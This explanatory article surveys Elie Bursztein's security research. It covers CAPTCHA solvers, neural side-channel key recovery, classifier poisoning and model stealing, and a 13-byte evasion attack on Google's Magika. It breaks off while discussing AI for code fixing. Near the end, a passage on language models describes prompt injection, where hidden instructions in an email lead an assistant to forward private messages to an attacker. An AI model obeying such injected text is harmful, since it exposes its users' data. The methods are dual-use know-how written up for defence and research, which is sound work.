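# Elie Bursztein on AI for cyber defence and attacks against AI systems

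## Bursztein's career and his early attacks using machine learning

Elie Bursztein is a Paris-born computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence for cybersecurity and on the security of AI systems. He is a Distinguished Research Scientist at Google DeepMind. Since about 2010 he has used machine learning to break other people's defences, built defences that rely on it, and studied how attackers get past them. He argues that AI will eventually return the advantage in cybersecurity to defenders.

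Bursztein earned an engineering degree from the Paris school EPITA in 2004 and a doctorate from ENS Cachan in 2008. His doctoral research applied game theory to network security, treating attacker and administrator as players who each choose moves with the other's likely replies in mind. He then held a postdoctoral position at Stanford. He joined Google in 2011 by his own account, or in 2012 according to Wikipedia. By 2019 he led its security and anti-abuse research team, according to his biography for that year's DEF CON hacker conference. In 2023 he moved to DeepMind, where he leads the development of Sec-Gemini, Google's AI for cybersecurity. Almost all of his papers have co-authors.

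Some of his best-known work does not involve AI. In 2017 he was on the team that found the first full collision of SHA-1, a function that reduces any file to a short fingerprint. The team used cryptanalysis to make two different files with the same fingerprint. According to his tutorial *Hacker guide to deep learning side channel attacks: the theory*, this took the equivalent of about 112 years of work on one graphics processor, compared with 12 million years by brute force. He and his colleagues also studied account hijacking, phishing and online harassment. A 2019 study with the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children measured reports of child sexual abuse imagery and showed the scale that human reviewers faced.

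Most of what follows involves classifiers, which are models that assign an input to a category, such as an email to spam or not spam. Engineers train a spam filter on many correctly labelled emails, using a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels, instead of writing its rules by hand. A false positive is a harmless input that a detector flags as harmful, such as a genuine invoice sent to the junk folder. A filter that makes this mistake once in a thousand harmless emails will misfile a million in every billion. A spam filter is a specialised model, small and good for one task, as is Magika, a Google tool that identifies file types. A large language model is a general model trained on very large amounts of text and often images. It follows instructions in ordinary language, so a security analyst can paste in a server log and ask what an intruder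 did.

In software security, a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, such as a login form that passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database. An exploit is a working attack that uses the flaw to cause harm, such as a line of text typed into that form that makes the database return every customer's password. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw.

### Breaking text CAPTCHAs

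A CAPTCHA ("Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart") is a puzzle that websites use to keep automated programs out. Around 2010, it was usually a row of distorted letters that the visitor had to type. Mail services used CAPTCHAs to stop spammers from opening accounts in bulk, and eBay used them to stop bots from posting scams.

Bursztein first measured how difficult these puzzles were for people. In *How good are humans at solving captchas?* (2010), Bursztein, Bethard and Fabry asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and an underground CAPTCHA-solving service to solve more than 318,000 CAPTCHAs from 21 schemes. People often found them difficult, especially the audio versions. The study also found that an attacker would do better with Mechanical Turk than with the underground service, which suggests that CAPTCHAs do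 not stop attackers who can hire people to solve them.

A year later, in *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011) built an automated solver, Decaptcha, and ran it against 15 schemes from popular sites. Decaptcha first removes the background and noise from the image. It then cuts the row of characters into pieces that hold one character each and scales the pieces to a standard size. A classifier recognises the character in each piece, and the program can then correct the result. For example, the news site Slashdot used real words, so looser cutting and a spell-checker raised the success rate there from 24% to 35%.

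Decaptcha's classifier learned to recognise characters from 500 labelled CAPTCHAs in 20 seconds on a desktop computer, and the choice of algorithm hardly mattered. Cleaning the images and cutting them into separate characters was harder, but most sites' designs had weaknesses an attacker could use. The games company Blizzard placed its letters over random screenshots to hide them, but drew them in a limited set of colours. Decaptcha tried each colour in turn, deleted everything else, and checked whether a plausible number of letter-sized clusters remained. It solved 70% of Blizzard's CAPTCHAs. Captcha.net scattered noise over the image. The program averaged the grey values of the eight pixels around each pixel, removed any pixel that scored too low, and repeated this until there were no more to remove. It solved 73%. eBay pushed its characters together so that no gap showed where to cut,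 but every eBay CAPTCHA had six digits of roughly equal width, so the program could guess the cuts, and 43% of its answers were right.

The success rate at which a captcha scheme counts as broken is partly a matter of convention. Designers had aimed for a machine success rate of no more than one in 10,000. Bursztein and his co-authors thought that too ambitious and called a scheme broken at 1%, measured on at least 1,000 images that were new to the solver. By that standard, their solver broke 13 of the 15 schemes, with success rates ranging from 2% on the blogging site Skyrock to 93% on Megaupload. It scored 0% on Google's scheme and reCAPTCHA. Google's scheme pressed the characters together and varied their number and width, so the solver could not guess where to separate them.

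That defence lasted until 2014, when Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues combined cutting and recognition in *The End is Nigh*. Their program finds every plausible cut from the bends in the upper and lower outline of the text. It keeps pieces between 90% of the width of the narrowest character seen in training and 110% of the width of the widest, and links them into a graph in which each path is one way to divide the whole row. A classifier scores every piece, and the program chooses the answer by a vote among the paths, weighted according to those scores. A wrong cut tends to produce a shape that resembles no letter, so it scores badly and paths that include it carry less weight.

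The drawback was computing time, and an early version could take nine hours on a 12-letter CAPTCHA. Discarding unlikely cuts reduced the time for a Baidu image from 246 seconds to 3.9 but lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. The practical version averaged 6.22 seconds on a laptop, close to human speed.

| Scheme | Decaptcha, 2011 | One-step solver, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu (2011 version) | 5% | 38.68% |
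| CNN | 16% | 51.09% |
| eBay | 43% | 51.39% |
| Wikipedia | 25% | 28.29% |
| reCAPTCHA (2011 version) | 0% | 22.67% |
| Yahoo | not tested | 5.33% |

Another group's hand-tuned attack did better on the 2011 reCAPTCHA, at 40.4%, but could not solve CNN's scheme. The one-step solver handled all the schemes with the same settings, which mattered more than any single score. CAPTCHA research had followed what Bursztein and colleagues call an "exploit-patch cycle", in which an attacker finds a flaw in one distortion, the site changes the distortion, and the attacker starts again by hand. A general solver removes most of that labour. When Baidu switched to hollow letters in 2013, the solver's success rate rose to 55.22%. On the web page for the 2011 paper, Bursztein and colleagues now warn that its attacks and its advice to designers are obsolete.

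### What distortion cost people

Sites could still have made the images harder, but people would also have made more mistakes. Bursztein's slides for a 2012 talk, *The Art of Breaking and Designing CAPTCHAs*, showed the designer's target as a "sweet spot", hard for a computer and easy for a human. In his own measurements, that sweet spot was very small. In the 2011 experiments, switching from digits alone to a mix of digits, capitals and small letters cut the classifier's accuracy from 100% to 92% and human accuracy from 98% to 82%. In 2014 the team pushed letters into each other pixel by pixel and tested people and the solver on the same kinds of image. By the time the solver's success rate neared zero, fewer than 20% of human answers were correct.

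The redesign of Google's CAPTCHA produced the fullest account of how these defences affect human accuracy. Bursztein, Moscicki and colleagues (2014), in *Easy Does It*, collected answers to nearly a million test images from some 27,000 Mechanical Turk workers. People tolerated up to three thin straight lines across the text, and each further line lowered accuracy by about six percentage points. Up to 2,000 random dots had no effect, and each further thousand also lowered accuracy by about six points. Any overlap between characters caused a steep drop, but overlap was also the best protection against cutting the text into separate characters.

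The researchers could not predict a design's difficulty from its individual features, as they had hoped, because about a fifth of the feature pairs interacted in ways that adding their separate effects did not capture. Their first design used digits. People read digits with 98% accuracy in isolation, but the design scored only 89.2% because overlap and a wavy baseline made 1 and 7 look the same. A font with a bar through the 7 raised accuracy to 97% in tests. Live traffic then showed that people also confused 0 and 8, though less often, and the team dropped 0, 1 and 7.

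Google put the new scheme into full use in September 2013. In a sample of about 20 million, people passed it 95.3% of the time, 6.7 percentage points more than before, and asked for a replacement image 55% less often. Google saw no significant change in abuse. It could use an easier image because it meant the scheme for low-risk cases and relied mostly on other anti-abuse systems for security. Bursztein and colleagues note that the abuse result is therefore weak evidence of the image's strength, and warn that other companies might not get the same result.

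In December 2014, Google introduced a checkbox with a hidden risk analysis after finding that its computers could read distorted text with 99.8% accuracy (The Next Web, 2014). As of 2026, general models that process both images and text can solve visual CAPTCHAs without special training, and a solver that improves with use has reached 85.4% across 16 types of puzzle, according to the research abstract in Schneier (2026), *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs*. However, Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, also relays the case of a powerful Claude model that had not settled on an answer to an odd-shape-out puzzle when the puzzle expired.

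### Predicting cards in Hearthstone

Bursztein, who also founded a non-profit for the heritage of playing cards, gave a talk at DEF CON in 2014 with Celine Bursztein on Hearthstone, Blizzard's online card game. Each player brings a hidden deck drawn from a large pool of cards, so the number of possible decks is practically unlimited. In practice, decks vary far less, because certain cards work only in combination, many are too weak to be worth playing, and a large share of players copy a deck from the internet.

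*Predicting a Hearthstone opponent's deck using machine learning* (Bursztein, 2014) describes a program that predicts an opponent's cards mostly by counting how often each pair of cards appears together, in any order, in recorded games. It ranks each unseen card by adding up how often that card appeared with each card the opponent has played. If the opponent has played Deadly Poison and Shiv, and Blade Flurry appeared 350 times with one and 400 times with the other, Blade Flurry scores 750. Bursztein trained the program on 45,000 games and tested it on another 5,000. Its top guess was right 66.3% of the time after two turns and more than 95% of the time between turns three and five. The top guess became less reliable later in the game, as fewer cards remained to predict. Counting triples instead of pairs made the results worse.

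The Burszteins had promised at DEF CON to release the tool, but Blizzard's developers called it "game-breaking". *I am a legend* (Bursztein, 2014) explains that the Burszteins did not release it because the developers objected that it would give its users an unfair advantage and take some of the decisions out of the game, and Bursztein agreed.

### Reading a key from a chip's power use

The third case is the most serious because it targets the encryption hardware in phones, bank cards and cryptocurrency wallets. A chip's power consumption varies slightly with the data it processes. A side-channel attack can sometimes use recordings of this variation during encryption to work out the secret key, without attacking the mathematics of the cipher. Older versions needed specialists to align the recordings and pick out the informative moments by hand. In their DEF CON talk *A Hacker Guide To Deep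 Learning Based Side Channel Attacks*, Bursztein and Picod (2019) showed how a neural network can learn from the raw recordings. They call the approach SCAAML, for side-channel attacks assisted with machine learning.

Their teaching example was TinyAES, an unprotected implementation of the standard cipher AES, on a common microcontroller. The attacker first takes a chip of the same kind, runs it with keys of his own choosing and records a power trace for each encryption; 65,536 traces are enough here. He then trains a network on them. The key itself is a poor thing to predict, because a real device does not load it afresh each time in a way that shows. So the network predicts an intermediate value, the result of combining one byte of the key with one byte of the input by exclusive-or (⊕), a bitwise operation that anyone who has the input can undo. For each trace *t* with known input byte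 $x_t$, the network gives a probability $P_t$ to each of the 256 possible values, and the attacker scores every candidate key byte *k*:

$$S(k) = \sum_t \log P_t(k \oplus x_t)$$

The candidate with the highest score wins. Sixteen such attacks, one per byte, recover a 128-bit key.

A side-channel attack can work even if its individual predictions are not very accurate. In *Hacker's guide to deep-learning side-channel attacks*, Bursztein (2021) reports 45% accuracy per trace, against 0.4% for random guessing, and two traces were enough to recover more than 90% of the byte values. The 2014 CAPTCHA solver also finds the right answer by combining many guesses that are each somewhat better than chance. Unlike the Hearthstone tool, the side-channel attack is public, with code, data and trained models.

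In *A Hacker's guide to reducing side-channel attack surfaces using deep-learning*, Bursztein and Picod (2020) presented SCALD, a debugger that helps engineers fix a leak by using the attack model to find the code that causes it. SCALD blanks out short stretches of the power trace and measures how far the model's accuracy drops, which shows when the key leaks. An emulator then matches those moments to processor instructions and then to a line of source code. On TinyAES, it identified line 213, where the program combines the key and the input. The Google slides for the talk label the comparison with other methods preliminary, and the results are mixed. For one key byte, blanking the four most revealing points cut accuracy from 100% to 17%, compared with 57% for a standard signal-to-noise measure. For another byte, the two methods gave similar results, at 42% and 44%.

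TinyAES has no protection, so success against it proves little about hardened chips. In the later paper *Generalized Power Attacks against Crypto Hardware using Long-Range Deep Learning*, Bursztein, Invernizzi and colleagues (2023) used one network design to attack a protected version of AES and four protected implementations of elliptic-curve signatures, a different family of cryptography. On the signatures, it recovered the top four bits of a secret number with 72% to 96% accuracy, enough for known mathematical methods to reconstruct the full key. Some of those protections had been considered safe. The targets were research implementations, not commercial products, and the paper's stated aim is to let chip designers without specialist training test their countermeasures during development. Adapting the model to a new chip takes a few hours of GPU time, which would also save money for an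 attacker who can get a clone of the target chip.

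## How attackers fool, poison and copy security classifiers

At Google, Bursztein defended systems against people who probed them much as he had probed CAPTCHAs. He described this work in four blog posts based on a talk at the 2018 RSA security conference. In the first, *Why AI is the key to robust anti-abuse defenses*, Bursztein (2018) argued that conventional defences were falling behind because users had come to see a single abusive comment or spam email as a failure, the volume and variety of content had grown enormously, and attackers now worked together to find a system's weakest point.

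His example was *The New York Times*, which announced in 2017 that it would close comment sections because it could not keep up with trolls. Google and its sister company Jigsaw supplied a classifier that scored each of the site's 11,000 daily comments for toxicity, so moderators could focus on the worst. The newspaper then reopened comments and extended them to more articles.

A classifier can generalise from examples, whereas a fixed rule catches only what its author foresaw. This helps with loosely defined categories such as spam. A classifier can also combine many weak signals into one decision. Bursztein reported that a deep-learning classifier added 3.5% to the coverage of Gmail's filter, mostly by catching advanced spam and phishing that the older parts missed.

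Attackers also make classifiers harder to train by changing their phishing pages to avoid detection, whereas engineers training a classifier to recognise cats can use the same photographs for years. According to *Challenges faced while training an AI to combat abuse*, the second post, 97% of the malicious attachments Gmail blocked on a given day differed from those it had blocked the day before. The new attachments were variations on recent attacks, so a classifier could still catch them if engineers kept retraining it on fresh examples.

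Reliable labels are scarce too. Bursztein asked readers which of two gushing reviews from Google's app store was fake, but both were real. Meaning also depends on context, so "I am going to kill you" may be a threat in an argument and a joke in a video game. Many Gmail users mark a mailing list as spam after joining it, which adds wrong labels to the training data. Gmail partly solved that problem in 2015 by making it easier to unsubscribe.

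Some products give a classifier very little information. For example, two sudden peaks in the view count of the "Gangnam Style" video on YouTube could have come from fraud or from popularity. For such cases, Bursztein recommended one-class classification, in which a model learns normal behaviour, with no need for examples of attacks, and flags whatever does not fit.

The operators of a classifier that blocks inputs have to decide which mistakes they can accept. In *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks*, Bursztein (2018) described this as a balance between false positives and false negatives (harmful inputs that the detector misses). For example, a stricter spam filter catches more spam but also misfiles more genuine invoices.

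### Three types of attack

In the last post, *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) divided attacks on classifiers into adversarial inputs, data poisoning and model stealing.

An adversarial input is one an attacker has altered so that a model misclassifies it but it still serves the attacker's purpose. One spammer noticed that when an email repeated the same multipart attachment, Gmail displayed only the last copy, so he added an invisible first part full of reputable web domains. Those domains made the email look trustworthy to the filter, but Gmail showed the recipient only the spam. Underground services sell similar help, such as testing a malicious file against every antivirus product.

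Bursztein advised making this trial and error harder. A system should reveal as little as possible, for example by withholding its confidence scores, and should limit how often one account or internet address can test it. He acknowledged that such limits feed a black market in accounts and addresses. He also recommended combining different detectors, because an attacker then has to get past all of them with the same input. Gmail used a reputation system, a simple linear classifier and a deep-learning classifier together.

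Some attacks are entirely new. When the price of bitcoin passed $10,000 in late 2017, criminals used stolen credit cards and hijacked accounts to mine cryptocurrency on Google's cloud computers. Google had not anticipated this, but mining uses a computer so differently from ordinary work that an existing anomaly detector caught it. Bursztein expected every classifier to eventually meet an attack that defeats it, and told defenders to rehearse their response.

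Data poisoning corrupts a model by feeding it misleading training data or feedback. Gmail's spam filter takes user reports into account, and between late November 2017 and early 2018, spammers made at least four large attempts to shift it by marking huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Bursztein calls this model skewing. He advised engineers to cap the share of training data that any small group of users can supply. He also advised them to run a retrained classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic before launch, and to require it to pass a test on a fixed set of known attacks and normal content.

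Attackers can also use false feedback to harm an innocent target, a tactic Bursztein calls feedback weaponisation. In 2017 a group of users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to push down its ranking. He recommended checking whether feedback is authentic, and combining it with other evidence, before penalising anyone. Someone who appears to benefit from an attack may also be innocent, because some attackers buy fake likes for other people's posts to hide their tracks or to get those people punished.

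Model stealing means copying a model, or learning about its training data, by querying it. An attacker can send a model many inputs, record the answers and train a copy on them, then repeatedly test spam against the copy without anyone noticing. The attacker can also try to work out whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in the training data. Bursztein described no Google incident of this kind. As a defence, he recommended PATE, a method from Ian Goodfellow and others that trains many models on separate parts of the data, combines their votes and adds random noise to the result to hide the influence of any single record. The noise offers less protection against copying, because the answers must stay accurate enough to be useful.

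An attacker can also control the input to a classifier without tampering with the model. *Cloak of Visibility*, which Bursztein co-authored with Invernizzi, Thomas and others, studied websites that show a harmless page to Google's scanner and a scam to human visitors. For high-risk search terms such as weight-loss supplements, 11.7% of the top 100 search results and 4.9% of ads did this. The team's detector loads each page as several kinds of visitor and compares the versions it receives. It was 95.5% accurate, with a false positive rate of 0.9%.

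### RETVec and disguised words

Spammers often disguise words by misspelling them, inserting invisible characters or swapping in look-alike letters, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a". Before a classifier can process text, a component called a vectorizer has to convert the words into numbers. Most vectorizers look up words or word fragments in a fixed vocabulary. A disguised word may be missing from that vocabulary, or may break into fragments that are useless to the classifier.

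Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RETVec*, replaced the vocabulary with a calculation that works on any string of characters:

1. RETVec takes up to 16 characters of a word and replaces each with its number in the Unicode standard. The Latin "a" is 97 and the Cyrillic "а" is 1072.
2. It writes each number as 24 binary digits, which gives 16 × 24 = 384 digits for the word.
3. A small neural network with about 230,000 parameters compresses these into a vector of 256 numbers, which acts as the word's position in a space with 256 dimensions.

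The team trained the network on 88.8 million distinct words in 157 languages, plus some random strings. They made 20 versions of each, 16 of them with deleted, inserted, substituted or swapped characters. Training used pairs of versions of the same word, and adjusted the network to bring their vectors closer together and push those of different words apart. "Invoice" and "invoise" therefore get similar vectors, and a spam classifier that uses those vectors treats the two words much alike. Look-alike letters are substitutions and invisible characters are insertions, so both resemble errors in the training data.

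In a test on news articles, three automated attacks that alter characters succeeded 44.8% of the time on average against a classifier that used RETVec, compared with 71.3% against one that used SentencePiece, a widely used vectorizer. Most of the improvement came from the way RETVec encodes characters, since the attacks succeeded 45.6% of the time when RETVec used the encoding alone, without its trained network. The network helped more against random typos, where it raised resilience by up to 15%.

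Google (2023) reported that RETVec improved Gmail's spam detection rate by 38%, reduced false positives by 19.4% and cut the model's use of Google's AI chips by 83%. In the paper, Bursztein and colleagues tested RETVec on Google's internal email data, holding the false positive rate at 0.80%. The 38% is the share of the spam missed by the old model that RETVec caught. The share of all spam caught rose by only about 0.51%. These two figures imply that missed spam fell from roughly 1.3% to 0.8% of all spam, still a large reduction for a service of Gmail's size.

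### Magika and file-type detection

Software often has to identify what kind of data a file contains. A code editor uses the type to colour the code, and an email service uses it to block programs and send documents to the right malware scanner. File names are unreliable because anyone can change them. The Unix tool `file`, which dates back more than fifty years, instead uses handwritten patterns that break easily. In one example, it recognised a line of JavaScript only after someone removed the spaces around an equals sign.

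In *Magika*, a paper Bursztein co-authored, Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to identify file types. The network, also called Magika, reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file, so a huge file takes no longer to classify than a small one. The model occupies about 1 MB and runs on an ordinary processor. It learned from 24 million files to distinguish 113 file types, and it gives a probability for each type. If no type passes the confidence threshold set for that type, Magika reports generic text or "unknown".

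The team scored the tools with the F1 measure:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For PDFs, precision is the share of files labelled PDF that really are PDFs, and recall is the share of all PDFs that the tool finds. The accuracy test used 1.2 million files, and the speed test used 1,130 files on a single processor.

| Tool | Average F1, types it supports | Average F1, all 113 types | Time per file in bulk |
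|---|---|---|---|
| Magika | 99% | 99% | 5.77 ms |
| `file` | 84% | 72% | 0.75 ms |
| `file`, MIME output | 88% | 70% | 0.67 ms |
| exiftool | 87% | 39% | 6.36 ms |
| trid | 87% | 70% | 51.57 ms |
| guesslang (text only) | 77% | 19% | 307.66 ms |

Only `file` was faster. Magika's advantage is largest on text formats such as source code. On PDFs and Windows programs, both common carriers of malware, `file` already scored 100%. The test is also weak evidence of how Magika handles deliberate deception, because the team excluded files from the scanning service VirusTotal if an antivirus engine had flagged them as malicious.

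Gmail uses Magika to detect an attachment's file type and decide which specialised malware scanner should examine it, because these scanners use too many resources to run on every attachment. Fratantonio and colleagues estimated that Magika sends several million files a day to scanners for Microsoft Office malware that would otherwise have gone unscanned. They also warned that attackers could study the published model and make small changes to a file so that Magika mislabels it.

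### Thirteen bytes

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tested that warning in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. The team included Bursztein and Nicholas Carlini, a specialist in attacks on machine learning. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for something else, Gmail may send it to a scanner that does not check for PDF malware. The attacker then needs to fool only Magika, the small router, and not the more sophisticated scanner behind it.

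Google had published Magika, and Gmail was running it with the same parameters, so anyone could calculate which bytes of a file most affected the model's output without having to steal the model. When the researchers in this study ignored whether the altered file would still work, changing five bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases. When they allowed only changes that kept the file working, in seven common formats including PDF, Word and ZIP, changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases, and changing more bytes raised that to 100%.

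Those rates are for Magika alone. The researchers demonstrated an attack on Gmail as a whole with one malicious PDF, which they sent with Google's permission to a second account of their own. It arrived, but they had chosen a sample that popular antivirus scanners did not detect, and they also had to get past Gmail's other file-type checks. The PDF lacked its usual file extension, so some recipients' computers might not have opened it. Gmail's layers of defence, which Bursztein had recommended in 2018, made the attack harder but did not stop it.

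Keeping the production model private gave Magika limited protection. When the team retrained Magika from a different random starting point and attacked it using only the public version, changing 10 bytes fooled it 35% of the time, compared with 90% when the attacker had the model itself. But an attacker can train several substitute models and look for changes that fool all of them, and such changes usually fool the hidden model too. This method also defeated versions with a different network design or a different choice of bytes to read. Training Magika on adversarial examples gave some protection, but it reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the examples had 10 altered bytes, and to below 90% when they had 15.

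The defence that worked best scrambles each 16-byte block of a file with a secret key before passing the file to the model. It uses a single round of the AES cipher instead of the usual ten or more. The scrambling is the same every time, so a model trained on scrambled files can still learn their patterns, but an attacker without the key cannot predict how changing a byte will alter the model's input. Scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. More rounds would hide the data better, but they reduced accuracy sharply.

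The researchers then simulated a well-funded attacker who trains 512 substitute models with different keys. The attack succeeded only 20% of the time when it changed 50 bytes. Google deployed the defence in Gmail before the paper appeared, and the team released the defence's code but kept the attack code private.

The drop from 90% to 20% compares two different attackers, one with the exact model and one without it, so secrecy accounts for part of the improvement. Nasr and colleagues say that an attacker who obtained the production model and its key, or who could test it a very large number of times, could still defeat it. They aimed to make sure Magika was no longer the easiest part of the system to attack, not to solve adversarial inputs in general, which researchers have failed to do in more than a decade.

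### Language models and agents

The technique that fooled Magika came from research on language models. Carlini, Nasr and others designed it to find text that changes a language model's behaviour when added to the end of a user's request. Nasr and colleagues then adapted it to search for bytes in a file.

Language models also face prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page. In Bursztein's taxonomy this is an adversarial input, but it can do more harm than getting one email past a spam filter, because a fooled assistant with access to someone's inbox could forward private messages to the attacker. Language models are exposed to data poisoning because they learn from text that strangers write, and to model stealing because many of them answer queries from the public. Google's Secure AI Framework, introduced in 2023,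 covers all of these risks.

Bursztein's 2018 advice to assume that a model will fail at some point suits agents particularly well, because a language model cannot reliably separate the instructions it should follow from the text it should only read. In a 2024 talk, he gave five recommendations for securing AI, and in 2026 he spoke about isolating coding agents by restricting their access to files and networks. Thoughtworks' *Sandboxed execution for coding agents* (2026) recommends this precaution as a default.

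## What language models do for defenders, from RSA 2024 to Sec-Gemini

Language models can also do part of a defender's work. In his 2024 RSA conference talk, *How Large Models Are Reshaping the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Bursztein covered four uses: reviewing what users post, analysing malicious documents, finding and fixing flaws in code, and writing up security incidents. Some of these already worked, but he said AI needed much more research before it would be reliable enough, according to SC Media's *RSAC 2024* (2024). His figures come from models now several generations old.

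### Reviewing content

Online platforms employ human raters to judge whether comments break their rules. Their decisions also serve as training labels for ordinary classifiers, so a new rule usually requires new labels and retraining. A language model can work without either because it can apply a rule written in plain English. The prompt Bursztein showed tells the model that it is an expert content moderator, lists the platform's policy as numbered points, and asks whether a comment violates it. The prompt ends with "Answer:", which the model completes with yes or no. When a new threat appears, staff only have to write a policy and perhaps add a few examples.

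Bursztein described three ways to combine such a model with human raters. In pre-filtering, the model filters out comments it classifies as harmless with high confidence, and people review the rest. In rapid escalation, it sends clear violations straight to enforcement, which also spares raters some of the worst material. In error detection, the model and a person label the same comment, and more raters review it if the model's label differs from the person's and has high confidence.

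His accuracy figures came from a study he co-authored, *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024). The study used 50,000 English comments that Google's raters had already judged. These included 10,000 violations of each of four policies, and 10,000 harmless comments used as the comparison for all four. The researchers tried several prompts on two versions of PaLM 2, Google's language model at the time, and the larger version did better overall.

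For three of the four policies, the most accurate prompt included five comments that raters had already judged. The system retrieved them because they were close in meaning to the comment under review. The table gives the larger model's results. The last two columns come from simulated queues in which half the comments were violations.

| Policy | Accuracy, best fixed prompt | Accuracy, retrieved examples | Harmless comments filtered out while keeping about 95% of violations | Violations escalated at about 95% precision |
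|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election misinformation | 98.7% | 98.2% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Hate speech | 90.3% | 91.1% | 86.6% | 60.6% |
| Violent extremism | 89.3% | 91.1% | 85.8% | 82.5% |
| Harassment | 87.2% | 90.1% | 85.2% | 48.8% |

Bursztein's slide lists the improvement on harassment as 3.9%, but the two accuracies printed beside it differ by 2.9 percentage points. The 3.9% figure is the gain over a different prompt, which used hand-picked examples and scored 86.2%.

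The same prompt can serve for both pre-filtering and escalation. The model assigns a probability *p* to the answer "Yes", and the operator treats a comment as a violation if *p* exceeds a threshold *T*. The operator can set *T* low for pre-filtering, to miss few violations, or high for escalation, to raise few false alarms. For hate speech and harassment, no threshold reached 99% precision.

The method's accuracy depended on the prompt. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled one of the five retrieved examples, accuracy on election misinformation fell from 98.2% to 94.0%. When they put all four policies into one prompt, without examples, accuracy on election misinformation dropped by 13.7 points, probably because that policy came last.

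Thomas and colleagues then tried the model on a live Google queue of user reports covering more than 20 policies. About 90% of the reports were mistaken. The model judged 2,700 items over 30 days without affecting any decisions, and the researchers estimated that it could have removed 41.5% of the queue while keeping 95.1% of the violations. At those rates, if a queue of 1,000 reports contained 100 real violations, the model would remove 415 reports, including about five of the violations.

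In a second trial, the model highlighted the words that had led to its verdict. The raters' recall (the share of violations they caught) rose by nine percentage points and their precision by 11, but they worked no faster. This evidence is weaker because the raters had volunteered for the feature and the trial had no separate comparison group, only the same raters' work from the previous two weeks. The researchers also warned that such help could bias raters towards agreeing with the model.

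All these accuracy figures measure agreement with Google's raters, who also make mistakes. The researchers reviewed 400 cases in which the model and a rater disagreed. They sided with the model in 49% of hate speech cases and with the rater in 43%; for violent extremism, the figures were 34% and 50%. The rest lacked enough context to decide.

An earlier study that Bursztein co-authored raises the deeper objection that people disagree about what counts as toxic. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues asked 17,280 people in the United States to each rate 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each comment, and there was some disagreement about 85% of the 107,620 comments. With other factors held constant, the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for participants who identified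 as LGBTQ+. Only half of the participants agreed with Perspective, the Jigsaw classifier used by *The New York Times*, on comments it scored as 90% likely to be toxic.

The 85% overstates everyday disagreement because the researchers oversampled comments that people tend to dispute. They also asked for personal opinions, whereas Google's raters apply a written policy. But a policy settles such disputes by replacing personal opinions with the platform's judgement, so a model with 90% accuracy reproduces that judgement well but may still be wrong by many users' standards. Kumar and colleagues found that adjusting the classifier's threshold to each person's ratings improved its accuracy by 86% on average.

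### Malicious documents and insider threats

Bursztein's 2024 results favoured specialised models for very large volumes of data. He had worked on a deep-learning scanner that blocks malicious documents in Gmail. By 2024, 69.6% of the malicious documents Gmail blocked combined text and images, 29.8% contained only text and 0.6% only images, so a general model that handles both looked promising. On a set of documents from VirusTotal, Gemini Pro reached 91% accuracy with only its prompt adjusted. Google's specialised model reached 99% and ran about 100 times faster.

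The general model therefore made about nine times as many mistakes. Bursztein concluded that language models cost too much to run on all of Gmail's traffic, though they could be useful at smaller scale. They could also explain their verdicts. For a fake PayPal invoice, the model's explanation was that the invoice pressed the reader to call within 24 hours and that its phone number did not match PayPal's. Bursztein added that the model would need to look up the correct number for the phone number check to be reliable.

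Facade, another specialised model, looks for employees who misuse their access to company data, or whose accounts an outsider has taken over. Google has used it since 2018, according to *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024), a paper Bursztein co-authored and USENIX Security published in 2026. Real cases are too rare and varied to train an ordinary classifier, so Facade learns which resources each employee is likely to use, much as a video site learns which films a viewer is likely to watch.

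One part of the network turns facts about the employee, such as their role, team, projects and meetings, into a vector. Another part does the same for the action, using information about who has previously opened the document or database. The anomaly score is the cosine distance between the two vectors, which is small when they point in similar directions:

$$f(a,c) = d_{\cos}\big(E_A(a),\,E_C(c)\big)$$

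Here *a* is the action, *c* is the employee's context, and $E_A$ and $E_C$ are the two parts of the network. The score is low when an engineer opens a design document from her own project and high when she opens an unrelated team's financial plans. Training treats nearly all recorded activity as innocent and creates artificial anomalies by mismatching employees and actions. As with RETVec, it pulls the genuine pairs together and pushes the others apart.

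This approach is called similarity learning. Bursztein worked on TensorFlow Similarity, an open-source library for it, and on Keras Tuner, which automates the search for good training settings.

In a company with 10 million events a day, a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce 10,000 false alerts a day. Facade's rate for single events can be as low as 0.0003%, which would produce about 30. Facade reduces false alerts further by ignoring an unusual event if several people with similar colleagues did much the same thing at about the same time. This assumes that an attacker can rarely control several employees' accounts at once.

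Kantchelian and colleagues tested Facade with simulated attacks mixed into real Google activity, and report that it found several unsuspected malicious events in its first weeks of use. They accept that keeping false alarms so low means missing more attacks. The method also relies on attackers behaving unusually for their role, so an employee who steals only the files they work with every day would be hard to detect.

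### Fixing code

Bursztein was more cautious about code. Language models could already help with fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. The models could write the small programs that feed those inputs in. But he labelled claims that the models could find vulnerabilities a "hype alert", because a new benchmark had shown that the results did not carry over to other code.

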